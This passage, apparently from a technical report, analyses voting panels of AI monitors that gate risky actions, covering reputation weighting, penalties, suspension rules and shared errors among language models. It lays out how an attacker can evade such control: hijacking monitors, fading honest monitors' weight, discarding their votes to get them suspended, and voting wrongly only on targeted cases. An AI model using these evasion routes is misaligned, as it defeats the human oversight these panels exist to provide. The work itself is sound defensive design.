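r ← (1 − γ)r + γ·correct

Here "correct" is 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 0.1, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.505 after six wrong votes and to 0.454 after the seventh. Scores that change this quickly are also noisy, because an honest monitor's score swings with every run of bad luck.

| Rule | Wrong votes in a row to fall from 0.95 to below 0.5 | Typical swing for a steady monitor that is right 90% of the time |
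|---|---|---|
| Beta without decay, after 1,000 votes | 901 | 0.01 |
| Beta with decay of 0.01 per round | 65 | 0.02 |
| Moving average, γ = 0.1 | 7 | 0.07 |

When a monitor votes every round under the decaying Beta rule, its evidence levels off at about 100 votes' worth, and from then on its score behaves almost exactly like a moving average with γ = 0.01. The Beta rule is more useful for new and idle monitors because it also tracks how much evidence there is.

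An operator can keep a fast score for raising alarms and a slow one for lasting decisions. Nugroho and colleagues combine a window of recent rounds with a long-term record that they update about once a month. The operator should adjust both scores for known changes rather than wait for new results to shift them. When a supplier replaces the model behind a monitor, the operator should immediately discard most of the old record because it describes a different model.

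### What the weighted-majority algorithm promises

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted-majority algorithm bases each monitor's voting power on its past mistakes. Every monitor starts with a weight of 1, and the panel follows the side with more total weight. Once the right answer is known, the algorithm halves the weight of each monitor that was wrong.

Its guarantee follows from two observations about the total weight. Whenever the panel is wrong, monitors holding at least half the weight were wrong, so the total falls to three-quarters or less of what it was. After M panel mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)^M. Meanwhile, a monitor that has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Combining the two gives

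M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

If the best of seven monitors makes 10 mistakes, the panel makes at most 30. This bound holds for any sequence of requests, even if the other six monitors are hostile, so it tolerates more faulty monitors than a limit of two out of seven.

But the bound only compares the panel with its best member. If every monitor misses the same kind of attack, m is large and the bound allows many panel mistakes. The bound is also loose. If the best monitor errs on 100 of 1,000 requests, it allows the panel up to 247 errors, whereas an unweighted majority of seven independent monitors with that error rate would make about three. The algorithm also needs the right answer after each decision, and it counts all mistakes equally, even one that results in a deleted database.

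Without decay or a cap, the weights become extreme. If one monitor has made no mistakes and the other six have made ten each, it outweighs all six together by about 170 to 1. An attacker who then takes it over can push through eight wrong decisions before the others outvote it, even if they are right every time.

### From scores to vote weights

When votes have different weights, the faulty monitors must together hold less than a third of the total weight. This follows from the derivation of n > 3f, with weights in place of head counts.

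How many monitors that represents depends on their scores. Three faulty monitors with a weight of 0.5 each do no harm to the guarantee in a panel with a total weight of 7, but one with a weight of 2.4 breaks it. An operator who wants to survive any f faulty monitors must therefore limit the spread of weights. In the worst case, the faulty monitors all have the highest allowed weight and the honest ones all have the lowest. The faulty weight then stays below a third only if

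lowest weight / highest weight > 2f / (n − f)

For seven monitors and f = 2, this ratio is 4/5, so weights can range only from just above 0.8 to 1, and scores have little influence. Weights can vary by almost a factor of two with ten monitors and f = 2, and by almost a factor of three with seven monitors and f = 1.

Johnson calculates an agent's weight from its own score and from EigenTrust, a method that gives more credit to agents whose supporters are themselves trusted. A floor keeps every agent's weight above zero, and newcomers start there. A cap prevents any one agent from dominating, but it applies to identities, so an attacker can get around it by registering several agents, as Johnson admits. EigenTrust is designed for large groups whose members rate one another, so an operator who scores seven known monitors directly has little need for it.

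In the published formula, the weight depends on α/(α + β), which decay leaves unchanged. An inactive agent therefore keeps its weight from this part of the formula, although Johnson writes that decay makes such agents lose influence. To reduce that weight, a designer could base it on a cautious estimate, such as the score minus one standard deviation. This estimate would be 0.89 for the newcomer with 15 correct votes and 0.92 for the monitor with 100 votes. Once absence lowers weight, the designer also has to choose what total the gate measures the votes against.

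### When absent monitors lower the bar

*Three fixes, three new attacks*, a June 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes problems that arise when voting weight fades with inactivity. Its example is a blockchain that weights validators by computing work, staked money and past contributions, and requires two-thirds of the weight for a decision. If only work and contributions fade, power shifts to validators who only stake money. If all three fade and the threshold stays at two-thirds of the original weight, the chain halts during quiet periods. If the threshold is two-thirds of the weight still present, an attacker can lower it by blocking the messages that show honest validators are active.

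In the running example, suppose an attacker cuts off the five honest monitors until their weights fade from 1.0 to 0.1, while the two faulty monitors keep a weight of 1.0 each. The total weight falls from 7 to 2.5.

The post proposes measuring the bar against the present weight or a floor, whichever is larger. The floor is a fixed share of the original weight, but the post does not specify the share. With a floor of 60%, or 4.2, the bar is two-thirds of 4.2, which is 2.8.

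| Two-thirds of what? | Weight needed | Two faulty monitors (2.0) | All seven together (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 4.67 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Present weight | 1.67 | Decide alone | Can decide |
| Larger of present weight and 60% of original | 2.8 | Blocked | Blocked |

The floor stops the two faulty monitors, but it also brings back the halt that the post's scheme is meant to avoid. Whenever the total weight of the monitors present falls below 2.8, the panel cannot decide, even unanimously. This is tolerable for a gate that refers undecided requests to a person, though an attacker who can cut monitors off can then force that person to handle every request.

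The post includes a challenge to find a coalition below the floor that can still decide. If three faulty monitors have weight 1.0 each and four honest ones have 0.1 each, the faulty three hold 3.0 and pass the bar of 2.8, although they had only 43% of the original weight. This refutes the claim if the floor means 60% of everyone's original weight. The wording could also mean 60% of the honest monitors' original weight (2.4 here), in which case the claim holds for any floor of at least 50%. Under either reading, a coalition with 40% of the original weight can decide alone once the honest monitors' weights have faded far enough.

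The floor also does not prevent contradictory certificates, even with only two faulty monitors. Suppose two honest monitors are still at 1.0 and the other three have faded to 0.1. The present weight is 4.3 and the bar is 2.87. The two faulty monitors can sign an approval with one of the active honest monitors and a rejection with the other, and each certificate has a weight of 3.0. Ruling this out for f = 2 would require a floor above six-sevenths of the original weight, or 86%. The bar would then be just above 4, and the five honest monitors could reach it alone only if their average weight stayed above 0.8, the same limit as before.

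Nugroho and colleagues go further and rebuild their voting groups around validators with good scores when others fail. They report that agreement continued with up to 62% of validators disconnected, and that a fallback mode ran with only three validators. Those tests mostly measured whether the system survived disconnection. Under the n ≥ 3f + 1 rule, a group of three cannot tolerate one Byzantine member, so the fallback mode keeps the system available but gives up protection against validators that lie.

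A small panel can avoid these problems by keeping one vote per monitor and the fixed threshold of five out of seven. The gate can then use scores as an extra condition, for instance by requiring the approving monitors' scores to average at least 0.8. This condition can block a certificate but cannot create a contradictory pair, so a corrupted score causes some extra referrals to the person on call but does not affect the voting guarantee.

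### Reputation in a simulated review panel

Johnson tested reputation-weighted voting in a simulation with 100 agents, none of which was a language model. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents were honest. The rest were agents that approved everything, malfunctioned, copied the voter with the highest reputation, gamed the rules, manipulated votes, or built up trust to exploit it later. In the stress scenario, only 25% were honest. In each run, five reviewers judged each of 1,000 items, half of which were good. Johnson ran every set-up 30 times. Precision is the share of accepted items that were good.

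| Set-up | Precision, moderate | Precision, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Simple majority | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Full protocol without a limit on earning reputation | 0.838 | 0.815 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |

Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 under stress. A commit-and-reveal scheme, which hides votes until everyone has voted, added 8.2 and 8.6 points. The full protocol still accepted 99% and 97% of the good items, so its higher precision did not come from rejecting more items overall. Limiting how much reputation an agent could earn reduced the gain by about a point but spread power more evenly.

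The ranking of the two mechanisms depends on the agents Johnson programmed. Johnson programmed a tenth of them to copy others, and hiding votes prevents copying. The scores were based on agreement with the weighted majority, with 15% of the signals flipped at random. Random flips imitate scattered errors but not a whole model family making the same mistake, which is when majority scoring does the most damage.

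Discussion before voting made no significant difference, though the simulation modeled it only as a boost to accuracy. Johnson also reports that no agent was ever sanctioned, yet the results list 3% to 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents as wrongly sanctioned. These statements contradict each other, so the sanction figures are unusable. Even at the best precision, about one in six accepted items was not good enough, which may be acceptable for a knowledge base but not for changes to a production system.

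Johnson also replayed 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X rate corrections to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, which come closest to a small panel, the protocol matched the programme's verdict in 99.5% of cases and a simple majority in 98.0%, a difference of about three notes out of 198. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched the verdict less often than a simple majority did, at 95.0% against 98.2%. The programme's verdicts come from the users' ratings, so this comparison doesn't show which method was closer to the truth.

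### Twelve robots and a red landmark

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a reputation system on twelve small physical robots with cheap cameras, which had to agree on the colour of a landmark that a tag marked as valuable. Every robot began with the same number of reputation tokens and staked a fixed share of them on each report. Voting on a proposal closed once the reports carried more than two-thirds of all the tokens that robots could stake on it, and the majority of the staked tokens decided the verdict. Attackers with less than a third of the tokens cannot supply that majority.

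After each decision, robots on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners, who also share newly issued tokens. The new tokens dilute the holdings of robots that did not vote. Without this dilution, attackers who refused to vote lost nothing.

In 200 trials with real robots, up to four attackers lied, stayed silent, did both, or physically blocked the landmark, and the swarm never agreed on a wrong answer. Pacheco and colleagues then simulated 400 longer runs with four attackers, exactly a third of the swarm. As the attackers lost tokens, the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports fell from 22 to 13. In five of the 400 runs, an honest robot's error combined with the attack, and the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. The team left these five runs out of their graphs because they lay outside the intended design, so the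 graphs show only runs in which the system recovered.

The result depends on robots with separate cameras that rarely misread a colour in the same way. Language models may misread a ticket in the same way, and the payment rule would then take tokens from the monitors that got it right. Suppose the seven monitors hold one token each and stake a third of it, with new tokens issued at the rate used in most of the simulations. The rule engine and the statistical detector correctly reject a change, but three language models wrongly approve it. These five reports are enough for a decision, and the three language models win. Each of them now holds 2 tokens, while the rule engine and the detector hold 0.67 each, so one shared mistake has given the three language models 64% of all tokens.

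## Suspending and penalising unreliable monitors

Taking tokens from monitors that disagree with the majority will sometimes penalise the only monitors that were right. Before penalising a monitor, the operator needs to know what the record of signed votes can prove.

### What the operator can prove

Suppose the rule engine signs both an approval and a rejection of the same firewall change in the same round. Anyone who has the two votes and the engine's public key can verify the offence without trusting the gate or understanding firewalls. But the votes don't show why the engine signed both. An attacker may have stolen the key, or an engineer may have restored the engine from a backup and left the old copy running.

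A missing vote proves much less, because the monitor may have crashed, the network may have failed or someone may have discarded the vote. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe how votes can be discarded in Tendermint, where the validator that proposes a block chooses which votes on the previous block to record, as long as it includes a quorum. It can leave out an honest validator's vote, and no later proposer can add it. In the running example, a hostile collector could get the statistical detector suspended by discarding the detector's votes. To prevent this, each monitor can also send its vote directly to the gate and keep a signed receipt.

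One proposed extension of Tendermint uses signed receipts to find validators that conspire to leave out others' votes. It also penalises network failures, whatever their cause, with suggested penalties of 10% of a validator's deposit the first time and 20% the second. The penalties give operators a reason to pay for reliable connections, but an attacker who can cut a validator's connection can make it lose part of its deposit.

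| What the gate observes | What it proves | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory votes from one key in one round | Someone used the key to break the protocol | Stop counting the key's votes and investigate |
| A vote with an invalid signature | Nothing about the named monitor, because anyone could have sent it | Discard the vote |
| Missing or late votes | Nothing about the cause | Keep count, and suspend only above a threshold |
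| A verdict that turns out to be wrong | The monitor made a mistake, or its evidence was false | Lower its score and retest it |

### Conflicting certificates expose their signers

When each certificate needs signatures from five of the seven monitors (q = 5), any two certificates share at least three signers, so two faulty monitors can't produce a contradictory pair in one round. If more monitors are faulty than the scheme allows, a contradictory pair can form, but an investigator can compare the two lists of signers and find at least three monitors that signed both.

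This property is called accountable safety. Any violation of safety produces proof against a sizeable group of participants, and never against an honest one. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a suitable protocol can provide it even if all but two participants are faulty. The gate must keep individual signatures for this purpose, since a threshold signature usually hides who signed.

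In *Optimal Multilevel Slashing for Blockchains*, Wood, Mendes and Pulaj group the validators of a large blockchain into committees and use a geometric pattern to decide which sets of committees count as quorums. They call the smallest possible overlap between two quorums the scheme's slashability, because every validator in the overlap can lose its deposit. In a small example with 15 committees, each quorum has seven, and any two different quorums share three, whereas two arbitrary sets of seven might share none. Users who want more assurance can wait for a larger quorum, because more validators would lose their deposits if its decision were reversed.

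A gate can offer similar levels by waiting for extra votes. Suppose there are seven monitors, and a five-vote certificate for the opposite verdict later appears. If the original certificate had five votes, the two certificates expose at least three monitors that signed both. If it had six votes, they expose at least four, and if it had seven, they expose all five signers of the later certificate. The operator could require six votes before deleting a database, but two silent monitors could then block the deletion.

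### Contradictions between rounds

Contradictory certificates can also come from different rounds, even if no monitor signs twice in the same round. Tendermint's validators, like HotStuff's, lock onto a block and may switch only if another block has won enough votes in a recent enough round. Switching without that justification is called amnesia. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain that Tendermint does not punish amnesia because the signed votes alone don't show what the validator had seen.

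Casper FFG, which Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith proposed for Ethereum in 2017, includes the justification for each vote in the vote itself. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Each vote links a source checkpoint, which must already have enough support, to a later target checkpoint. When validators with two-thirds of the stake sign the same link, they justify the target. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a link with two-thirds support connects it to the next checkpoint.

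Under Casper's two rules, a validator must not sign two different votes with targets at the same height, or a vote that spans another of its votes. For example, a link from height 3 to 6 spans one from 4 to 5.

Suppose validators make a checkpoint at height 4 final by signing the link from 4 to 5, and a contradictory checkpoint higher up on another branch also becomes final. There are two ways this could have happened:

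- The other branch has a justified checkpoint at height 4 or 5. Two-thirds of the stake then backed each of two targets at the same height, so at least one-third backed both.
- The other branch skipped both heights with a link such as 3 to 6. Two-thirds signed that link and two-thirds signed the link from 4 to 5, so at least one-third broke the rule against spanning votes.

In both cases, the votes are enough to identify the offenders. A monitor panel that runs over several rounds can do the same by requiring each monitor that changes its verdict to cite the certificate that justified the change. If a monitor has confirmed an approval and later signs a rejection without a valid citation, the two votes prove the offence.

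Hardware can also prevent double signing. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a design in which every validator has a small piece of trusted hardware that accepts only one value for each protocol step. With this hardware and digital signatures, 2f + 1 validators can tolerate f faulty ones, so a group of seven would tolerate three. That guarantee depends on the trusted hardware, but even an ordinary signing device limited to one signature per round would prevent the accident with the backup copy.

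### Finding who caused a stall

If three of the seven monitors stop voting, no certificate can form, and there are no contradictory signatures to examine. Lewis-Pye and colleagues studied when participants can still prove who caused such a stall, a property they call accountable liveness. They proved that, for protocols that tolerate the greatest possible number of faults, this requires that fewer than half the participants be faulty and that the network be unreliable less than half the time over any sufficiently long period.

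The method has participants blame others for each round that fails. The protocol ensures that honest participants never blame one another while the network is reliable. Because most participants are honest, a majority can blame an honest one only when the network is unreliable. If the network was reliable for most of a long stall's rounds, anyone whom a majority blamed in more than half of all the rounds in the stall must be faulty.

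With seven monitors, three of them faulty, this simple count is enough. If the four honest monitors agree on the verdict, all three faulty monitors must withhold their votes to block it, since any one of them could supply the fifth vote. The honest monitors therefore blame all three in every reliable round.

In a larger group, the faulty participants can take turns being silent so that none of them is blamed in more than half the rounds, so the full procedure also compares rounds. In each reliable round, at least one-third of the participants receive majority blame, and all of them are faulty. Since fewer than half the participants are faulty, the blamed groups in any two reliable rounds must share at least a sixth of the participants. The procedure keeps only the rounds that have this overlap with at least half the others. These include every reliable round, and at least one faulty participant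 must have received majority blame in more than half of them. By the paper's formula, with 99 participants, up to 39 of them faulty, a refined version identifies about 30 faulty ones if the network is unreliable 20% of the time and about 27 if it is unreliable a third of the time.

The method doesn't work if half the participants are faulty, because the two halves can accuse each other of silence and an investigator can't tell which half is lying. It also doesn't work if the network fails half the time, because honest monitors that are cut off in half the rounds can have the same record as hostile monitors that are silent in the other half.

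To use this method, an operator must measure the network separately, for example by exchanging short test messages with each monitor's host. The operator should also blame monitors only for missing votes, not for honest dissent.

Babylon, another design in Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi's survey, gives validators a second way to deliver their votes. After someone posts evidence of a stall, validators must publish their votes on a separate blockchain secured by Bitcoin's miners. A validator whose vote doesn't appear there within a grace period loses its deposit. The operator of a monitor panel could similarly use a shared log at another hosting company, but this also requires messages to reach the log within a known time.

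### Penalties on working blockchains

Ethereum punishes contradictory votes much more severely than absence. A validator that breaks either Casper rule immediately loses part of its deposit and must leave the group. It later loses a further amount that rises with the share of all stake penalised around the same time, so an operator who accidentally runs one validator twice loses little. If that share reaches about one-third, roughly what is needed to finalise contradictory checkpoints, the offenders lose their whole stake. Operators also have a reason to run different software, because a shared bug would be expensive.

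Each missed vote costs an Ethereum validator a small amount. If the network cannot finalise checkpoints for some time, an "inactivity leak" steadily reduces the deposits of absent validators until the active ones again hold two-thirds of the stake. Lewis-Pye and colleagues call such leaks heuristics and present their proof as a rigorous foundation for them. The leak treats a validator that lost its connection the same as one that left. During a very long network split, each side could therefore drain the other's stake and finalise its own history. The gate in the running example can avoid this risk by referring undecided requests to a person.

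The Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building blockchains on Tendermint's successor, counts each validator's missed votes over a sliding window of recent blocks. If a validator's votes appear in less than a minimum share of those blocks, the chain excludes it for at least a set time and can take part of its deposit. Each chain sets its own window length, minimum share, exclusion time and penalty.

Cosmos permanently removes a validator that double-signs. This rule also limits the cost of an accident. A misconfigured machine can sign contradictory votes on many blocks before anyone notices, but the validator is penalised only once because the chain removes it after the first penalty.

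These penalties only work while the chain still holds the deposit. Validators that have withdrawn their money can use their old keys to sign a false history without losing a deposit. Chains therefore make validators wait before withdrawing, so that evidence has time to appear. The same delay makes sense for a monitor's deposit. The operator should also record the last round in which each retired key was valid.

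### TRUST and the price of a wrong verdict

Blockchains mostly penalise breaches of the protocol. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, also penalise verdicts. Their system checks the written reasoning of language models by splitting it into segments and assigning each one to programs, language models or people. Auditors put up deposits and commit to their votes before revealing them. If a human auditor votes against the eventual consensus, the chance of losing money depends on the auditor's reputation score r:

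p = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

With illustrative values of p_min = 0.05 and p_max = 0.5, an auditor with r = 0.9 has a 9.5% chance of a penalty, compared with 36.5% for one with r = 0.3. An auditor with a good record therefore usually avoids a penalty for an occasional mistake.

If a vote that matches the consensus earns R and a penalty costs P, an honest auditor with error rate ε can expect to earn this much per vote:

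(1 − ε)R − εPp

Huang and colleagues use R = 6, P = 8 and ε = 0.3. With p_max = 0.5, an honest auditor earns at least 3.0 per vote on average, while one that always votes wrongly loses 4.0. The 2025 paper set p_min to 0.2. In the longer version in *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that this was below the 0.33 their theorem required and raised it to 0.35. The illustrative value of 0.05 would also be too low.

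In both papers, the calculated chance of a malicious auditor breaking even over 1,440 votes is below 10⁻²⁷, but this assumes that the auditor always votes wrongly. The following table uses the 2026 parameters and sets each auditor's reputation to its long-run rate of agreement with the consensus.

| Auditor | Agreement with consensus | Expected earnings per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Always votes wrongly | 0% | −4.0 |
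| Honest, with a 30% error rate | 70% | 3.3 |
| Approves everything when 80% of segments are sound | 80% | 4.2 |
| Votes wrongly only on the 1% of cases an attacker cares about | 99% | 5.9 |

The honest auditor earns less than one that does no work, and the selective attacker earns the most. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of reasoning segments are correct, and they recognise that auditors may therefore approve everything. To detect this, they suggest planting errors of varying difficulty. An honest auditor's approval rate should change with difficulty, unlike that of an auditor that approves everything. The selective attacker is harder to catch because it can judge the planted cases correctly.

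The formula also assumes that the consensus is correct. If the five language models in the running example wrongly approve a change, the rule engine and the statistical detector risk a penalty for rejecting it. Suppose this happens ten times in a row, both of these monitors start with r = 0.9, and the illustrative probabilities apply. With TRUST's default update rate of 0.1, each of the two correct monitors can expect to lose about 19 units, while each of the five mistaken ones earns 60. Penalties for wrong verdicts, like scores, should therefore be based on planted cases or later outcomes.

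In the 2025 experiments, Huang and colleagues tested the system on 200 reasoning samples with known errors and flipped some of the auditors' votes at random.

| Method | Accuracy, no votes flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Majority vote among language models | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Best single model | 67.7% | 60.5% |

TRUST was the most accurate at both levels, but its lead over the majority vote shrank from 3.7 to 2.0 percentage points. This contradicts the paper's statement that the gap widens as more votes are corrupted. Random flips are also easier to withstand than a coordinated attack on chosen cases.

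In a separate trial, 15 doctoral students checked ten maths problems alongside models and programs. TRUST scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for people alone. Replacing TRUST's way of dividing the reasoning with random or fixed-length segments lowered the score to 0.40. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, and neither experiment tested whether penalties improve anyone's behaviour.

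The 2026 version adds a way to separate an agent's own mistakes from those it inherits. It examines agents in the order information passed between them and treats an agent as a root cause only if it produced a bad result from good input. A reviewer that approves faulty work counts as negligent. The same distinction would protect monitors that voted correctly on a log someone had altered before they received it. Huang and colleagues report that their method identified the root cause 70% of the time, compared with 54–63% for standard methods. This is useful for directing an investigation but too unreliable to trigger automatic penalties.

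### What a penalty means for software

A language model used as a monitor may have no money and no memory of its last mistake, so a penalty such as a lost deposit can improve its work only if a person responds to the penalty.

When an outside company runs a monitor, a deposit gives that company a reason to protect its keys and test its updates. If one company owns all seven monitors, a fine only moves money between its departments. A deposit is also a weak deterrent when an attacker stands to gain a lot. If the chance of proving an offence is 50%, a deposit of $50,000 deters only attacks worth less than $25,000, and a customer database may be worth far more. A deposit doesn't deter an outsider who hijacks a monitor, because the money at risk belongs to someone else.

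Revoking a monitor's key protects the gate whether or not any monitor changes its behaviour as a result. This is the right response to double signing, because a stolen key remains dangerous even if the monitor it belongs to is sound. Lowering a monitor's voting weight limits the harm from poor judgement, but with seven monitors and f = 2, the weights can't vary enough for this to have much effect.

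For honest errors, recertification is usually the most useful response. The operator takes the monitor off the panel, finds the cause of the errors, and tests the monitor on cases with known answers before letting it vote again. The operator should also recertify a monitor when a supplier replaces its underlying model, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

### A suspension ladder

An honest monitor will miss some votes, so the suspension threshold must allow for bad luck. Suppose an honest monitor misses each vote with probability 2%, independently of the others, and the operator checks the monitor's record after every 100 votes. The table gives the chance that this monitor and two less reliable ones reach each threshold.

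| Missed votes out of 100 | Step | Honest monitor, misses 2% | Misses 10% | Misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Warning | 5.1% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 8 or more | Probation | 0.09% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 10 or more | Suspension | 0.003% | 55% | 99.8% |

With 1,000 requests a day, seven monitors undergo about 25,500 such checks a year. If all seven are honest, the operator can expect about 1,300 warnings, 24 cases that reach the threshold for probation and one that reaches the threshold for suspension. If five missed votes triggered suspension, all 1,300 warnings would be false suspensions. A sliding window would produce more false alarms than these separate blocks because it tests the record after every vote.

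Real failures also tend to cluster. At 1,000 requests a day, an outage of about 15 minutes makes a monitor miss ten votes, even if it works perfectly for the rest of the week. The operator should therefore record a continuous outage as one incident and check for a shared cause before suspending any monitor. Otherwise, a failure at the company that hosts both family A models could get two honest monitors suspended at once.

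A workable ladder has five steps:

1. **Warning.** The gate notifies the person responsible for the monitor and continues to count its votes.
2. **Probation.** The monitor still votes while the operator tests its connection, gives it more planted cases and prepares a replacement.
3. **Suspension.** The gate stops counting the monitor's votes but continues to send it requests and record its answers. Proven double signing leads straight to this step, and the operator revokes the key.
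4. **Appeal.** The person responsible can present signed receipts, host logs or evidence of a network failure. Someone who runs neither the gate nor the monitor should decide the appeal.
5. **Return.** The monitor votes on 100 requests without affecting the result. It rejoins if it misses fewer than five and passes the planted cases. After double signing, it also needs a new key and an explanation of what happened to the old one.

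An honest monitor that misses 2% of its votes would pass the attendance test on its first attempt about 95% of the time. Wrong verdicts need separate thresholds because they are harder to count than missed votes and may normally be much more common.

### Removing a monitor changes the fault limit

Suppose the gate suspends an honest monitor while two faulty ones remain. That leaves six monitors, but tolerating two faults requires at least seven, whatever the value of q.

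| Votes needed from six monitors | Two faulty monitors remain | One faulty monitor remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Contradictory certificates can form | Safe, and one silent monitor can't block a decision |
| 5 | Safe, but two silent monitors block every decision | Safe, but all five honest monitors may have to agree |

With a quorum of q = 4, two honest monitors can approve a change and the other two can reject it if the faulty pair signs both verdicts. With q = 5, the four honest monitors can't reach a decision without a faulty monitor's vote. Suspending an honest monitor therefore affects liveness in the same way as a third monitor going silent.

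The gate should keep q = 5 during a suspension, even though more requests may go to the person on call. Even proof that the suspended monitor was faulty does not always justify lowering q. If at most two of the original seven were faulty, at most one faulty monitor remains. But if the suspended monitor was a family A model that an attacker compromised through its supplier, the other family A model may also be compromised.

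Keeping monitors in reserve is a better solution. The operator needs at least 3f + 1 + s monitors in total to keep 3f + 1 active while s are suspended or under repair. The next table assumes that each monitor is unavailable 2% of the time, independently of the others.

| Monitors in the pool | Chance that fewer than seven are available |
|---|---|
| 7 | 13% |
| 8 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.06% |

The reserves should regularly judge real requests without affecting the decision, so that the operator knows they work. Ideally, a reserve should do the same kind of checking as the monitor it replaces. Replacing the rule engine with a sixth language model restores the number of votes but loses the different kind of check that the rule engine provided.

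Changing the panel can cause contradictory certificates if the gate runs as several copies. Suppose one copy still uses the old panel while another has replaced monitor 7 with monitor 8. The two panels share six monitors, and two of them are faulty. The first copy can collect votes from monitor 7, two honest shared monitors and both faulty ones. The second can collect opposite votes from monitor 8, the other two honest shared monitors and the same faulty pair. Each copy has a valid five-vote certificate.

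To prevent this, the operator gives each panel a version number, and every vote includes it. The old panel approves the replacement with five signatures, and each honest signer then refuses to vote under the old number. At least three of those signers are honest, so at most four monitors can still vote as members of the old panel, and a certificate needs five. If an earlier request may already have led to an action, the new panel must carry over that request's certificate before it handles anything else. With a single gate, the operator can close all open rounds, change the list and start new rounds.

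Four rules follow for the running example:

- Keep at least eight monitors in the pool, with seven active at any time, and preferably nine.
- Don't suspend a monitor for missed votes until a replacement is ready. Stop counting a double signer's votes immediately, even if there is no replacement.
- Limit automatic suspensions to the number of reserves, and have a person decide on any others.
- Never lower q because monitors are absent. If fewer than five are active, refer every request to the person on call.

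Limiting automatic suspensions also protects against an attacker who delays honest monitors' votes to get them removed. Without the limit, the attacker could shrink the panel until the monitors they control could block every decision.

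## When honest monitors make the same mistake

Suspensions and penalties don't help when every monitor has followed the rules. Suppose the ticket for the firewall change wrongly describes the production database as a test copy. All five language models rely on that description and approve the change. Their five votes are enough for the gate to open the database to the internet, even though the rule engine and the statistical detector reject the change.

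He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem and prove, in their July 2026 paper of that name, that no rule based only on who voted and how they voted can prevent it. The proof compares two cases with identical votes, one where the database is a test copy and the change is harmless, and one where it is the production database and the change is harmful. A gate that acts in the first case must also act in the second, because it receives only the votes. To do better, the designer must add something from outside the vote, such as a program that checks the action reliably, evidence that settles the question by itself, or a measured limit on how many honest monitors will approve the same harmful action.

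### What Byzantine theory assumes

Byzantine fault tolerance proofs require only that the number of faulty monitors stay at or below f, so the faults need not be independent. With f = 2, the proofs still hold if the two faulty monitors run the same model, fail at the same moment or take orders from one attacker. A shared mistake can push the number of faulty monitors above f because five monitors can make it as easily as one.

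A designer who assumes that monitors fail independently usually does so when choosing f. The designer may know how often one monitor fails and calculate that three will almost never fail together, but that calculation is correct only if the failures are independent.

### What one shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose each of the seven monitors wrongly approves 10% of unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more approve the same unsafe request is

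21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

or about 1.8 cases in 10,000. Now suppose that half of each monitor's errors come from one cause that misleads all seven at once. That cause is present in 5% of unsafe requests, so five or more monitors err together in about 5 cases in 100, roughly 280 times as often. Each monitor is still wrong 10% of the time, so its individual score would not reveal the problem.

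Adding monitors of the same kind doesn't help. As He and Yu prove, if a cause misleads enough monitors to form a certificate, wrong certificates occur at least as often as that cause. Seventy monitors with the same weakness would fail in the same 5 cases in 100.

A common summary of shared error is the effective number of monitors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two monitors' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two monitors always err together. With n = 7 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 7/4, or 1.75, so the average of the seven votes is only as precise as the average of 1.75 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2, however many monitors are added.

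The effective number is a poor guide to the rare joint failures that produce wrong certificates. He and Yu point out that two panels can have the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations but very different chances that many members err at once. The table compares two such panels, each with seven monitors and q = 5. In both, each monitor errs on 10% of unsafe requests, every pair has a correlation of 0.44, and the effective number is 1.9.

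| | All-at-once panel | Four-at-a-time panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the shared cause does | Misleads all seven monitors on 4.7% of unsafe requests | Misleads a random four monitors on 17.5% of unsafe requests |
| Wrong certificates, no hostile monitor | 4.7% | None |
| Wrong certificates, one hostile monitor | 4.7% | 7.5% |

The four-at-a-time panel never fails while all its members are honest, but it does worse than the other panel once one member is hostile. The effective number is the same for both panels, so the operator has to count how many monitors err together on each request.

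### Allowances for mistaken and missing votes

He and Yu keep f for monitors that break the protocol and add two allowances for those that obey it. The allowance e is the largest number of honest monitors that will approve the same harmful action. The allowance u is the largest number of honest monitors that will fail to support a safe action, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. Each allowance may be exceeded with a small probability δ, which the operator chooses.

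| Purpose | Condition | With n = 7, f = 1 and q = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate for a harmful action | q > f + e | e can be at most 3 |
| No contradictory certificates | 2q − n > f | Holds, because 3 > 1 |
| A safe action can get a certificate | q ≤ n − f − u | u can be at most 1 |

A harmful action can collect votes from f hostile monitors and e mistaken ones, so q must be larger than f + e. The rule against contradictory certificates stays the same, because a mistaken honest monitor still signs only one verdict per round.

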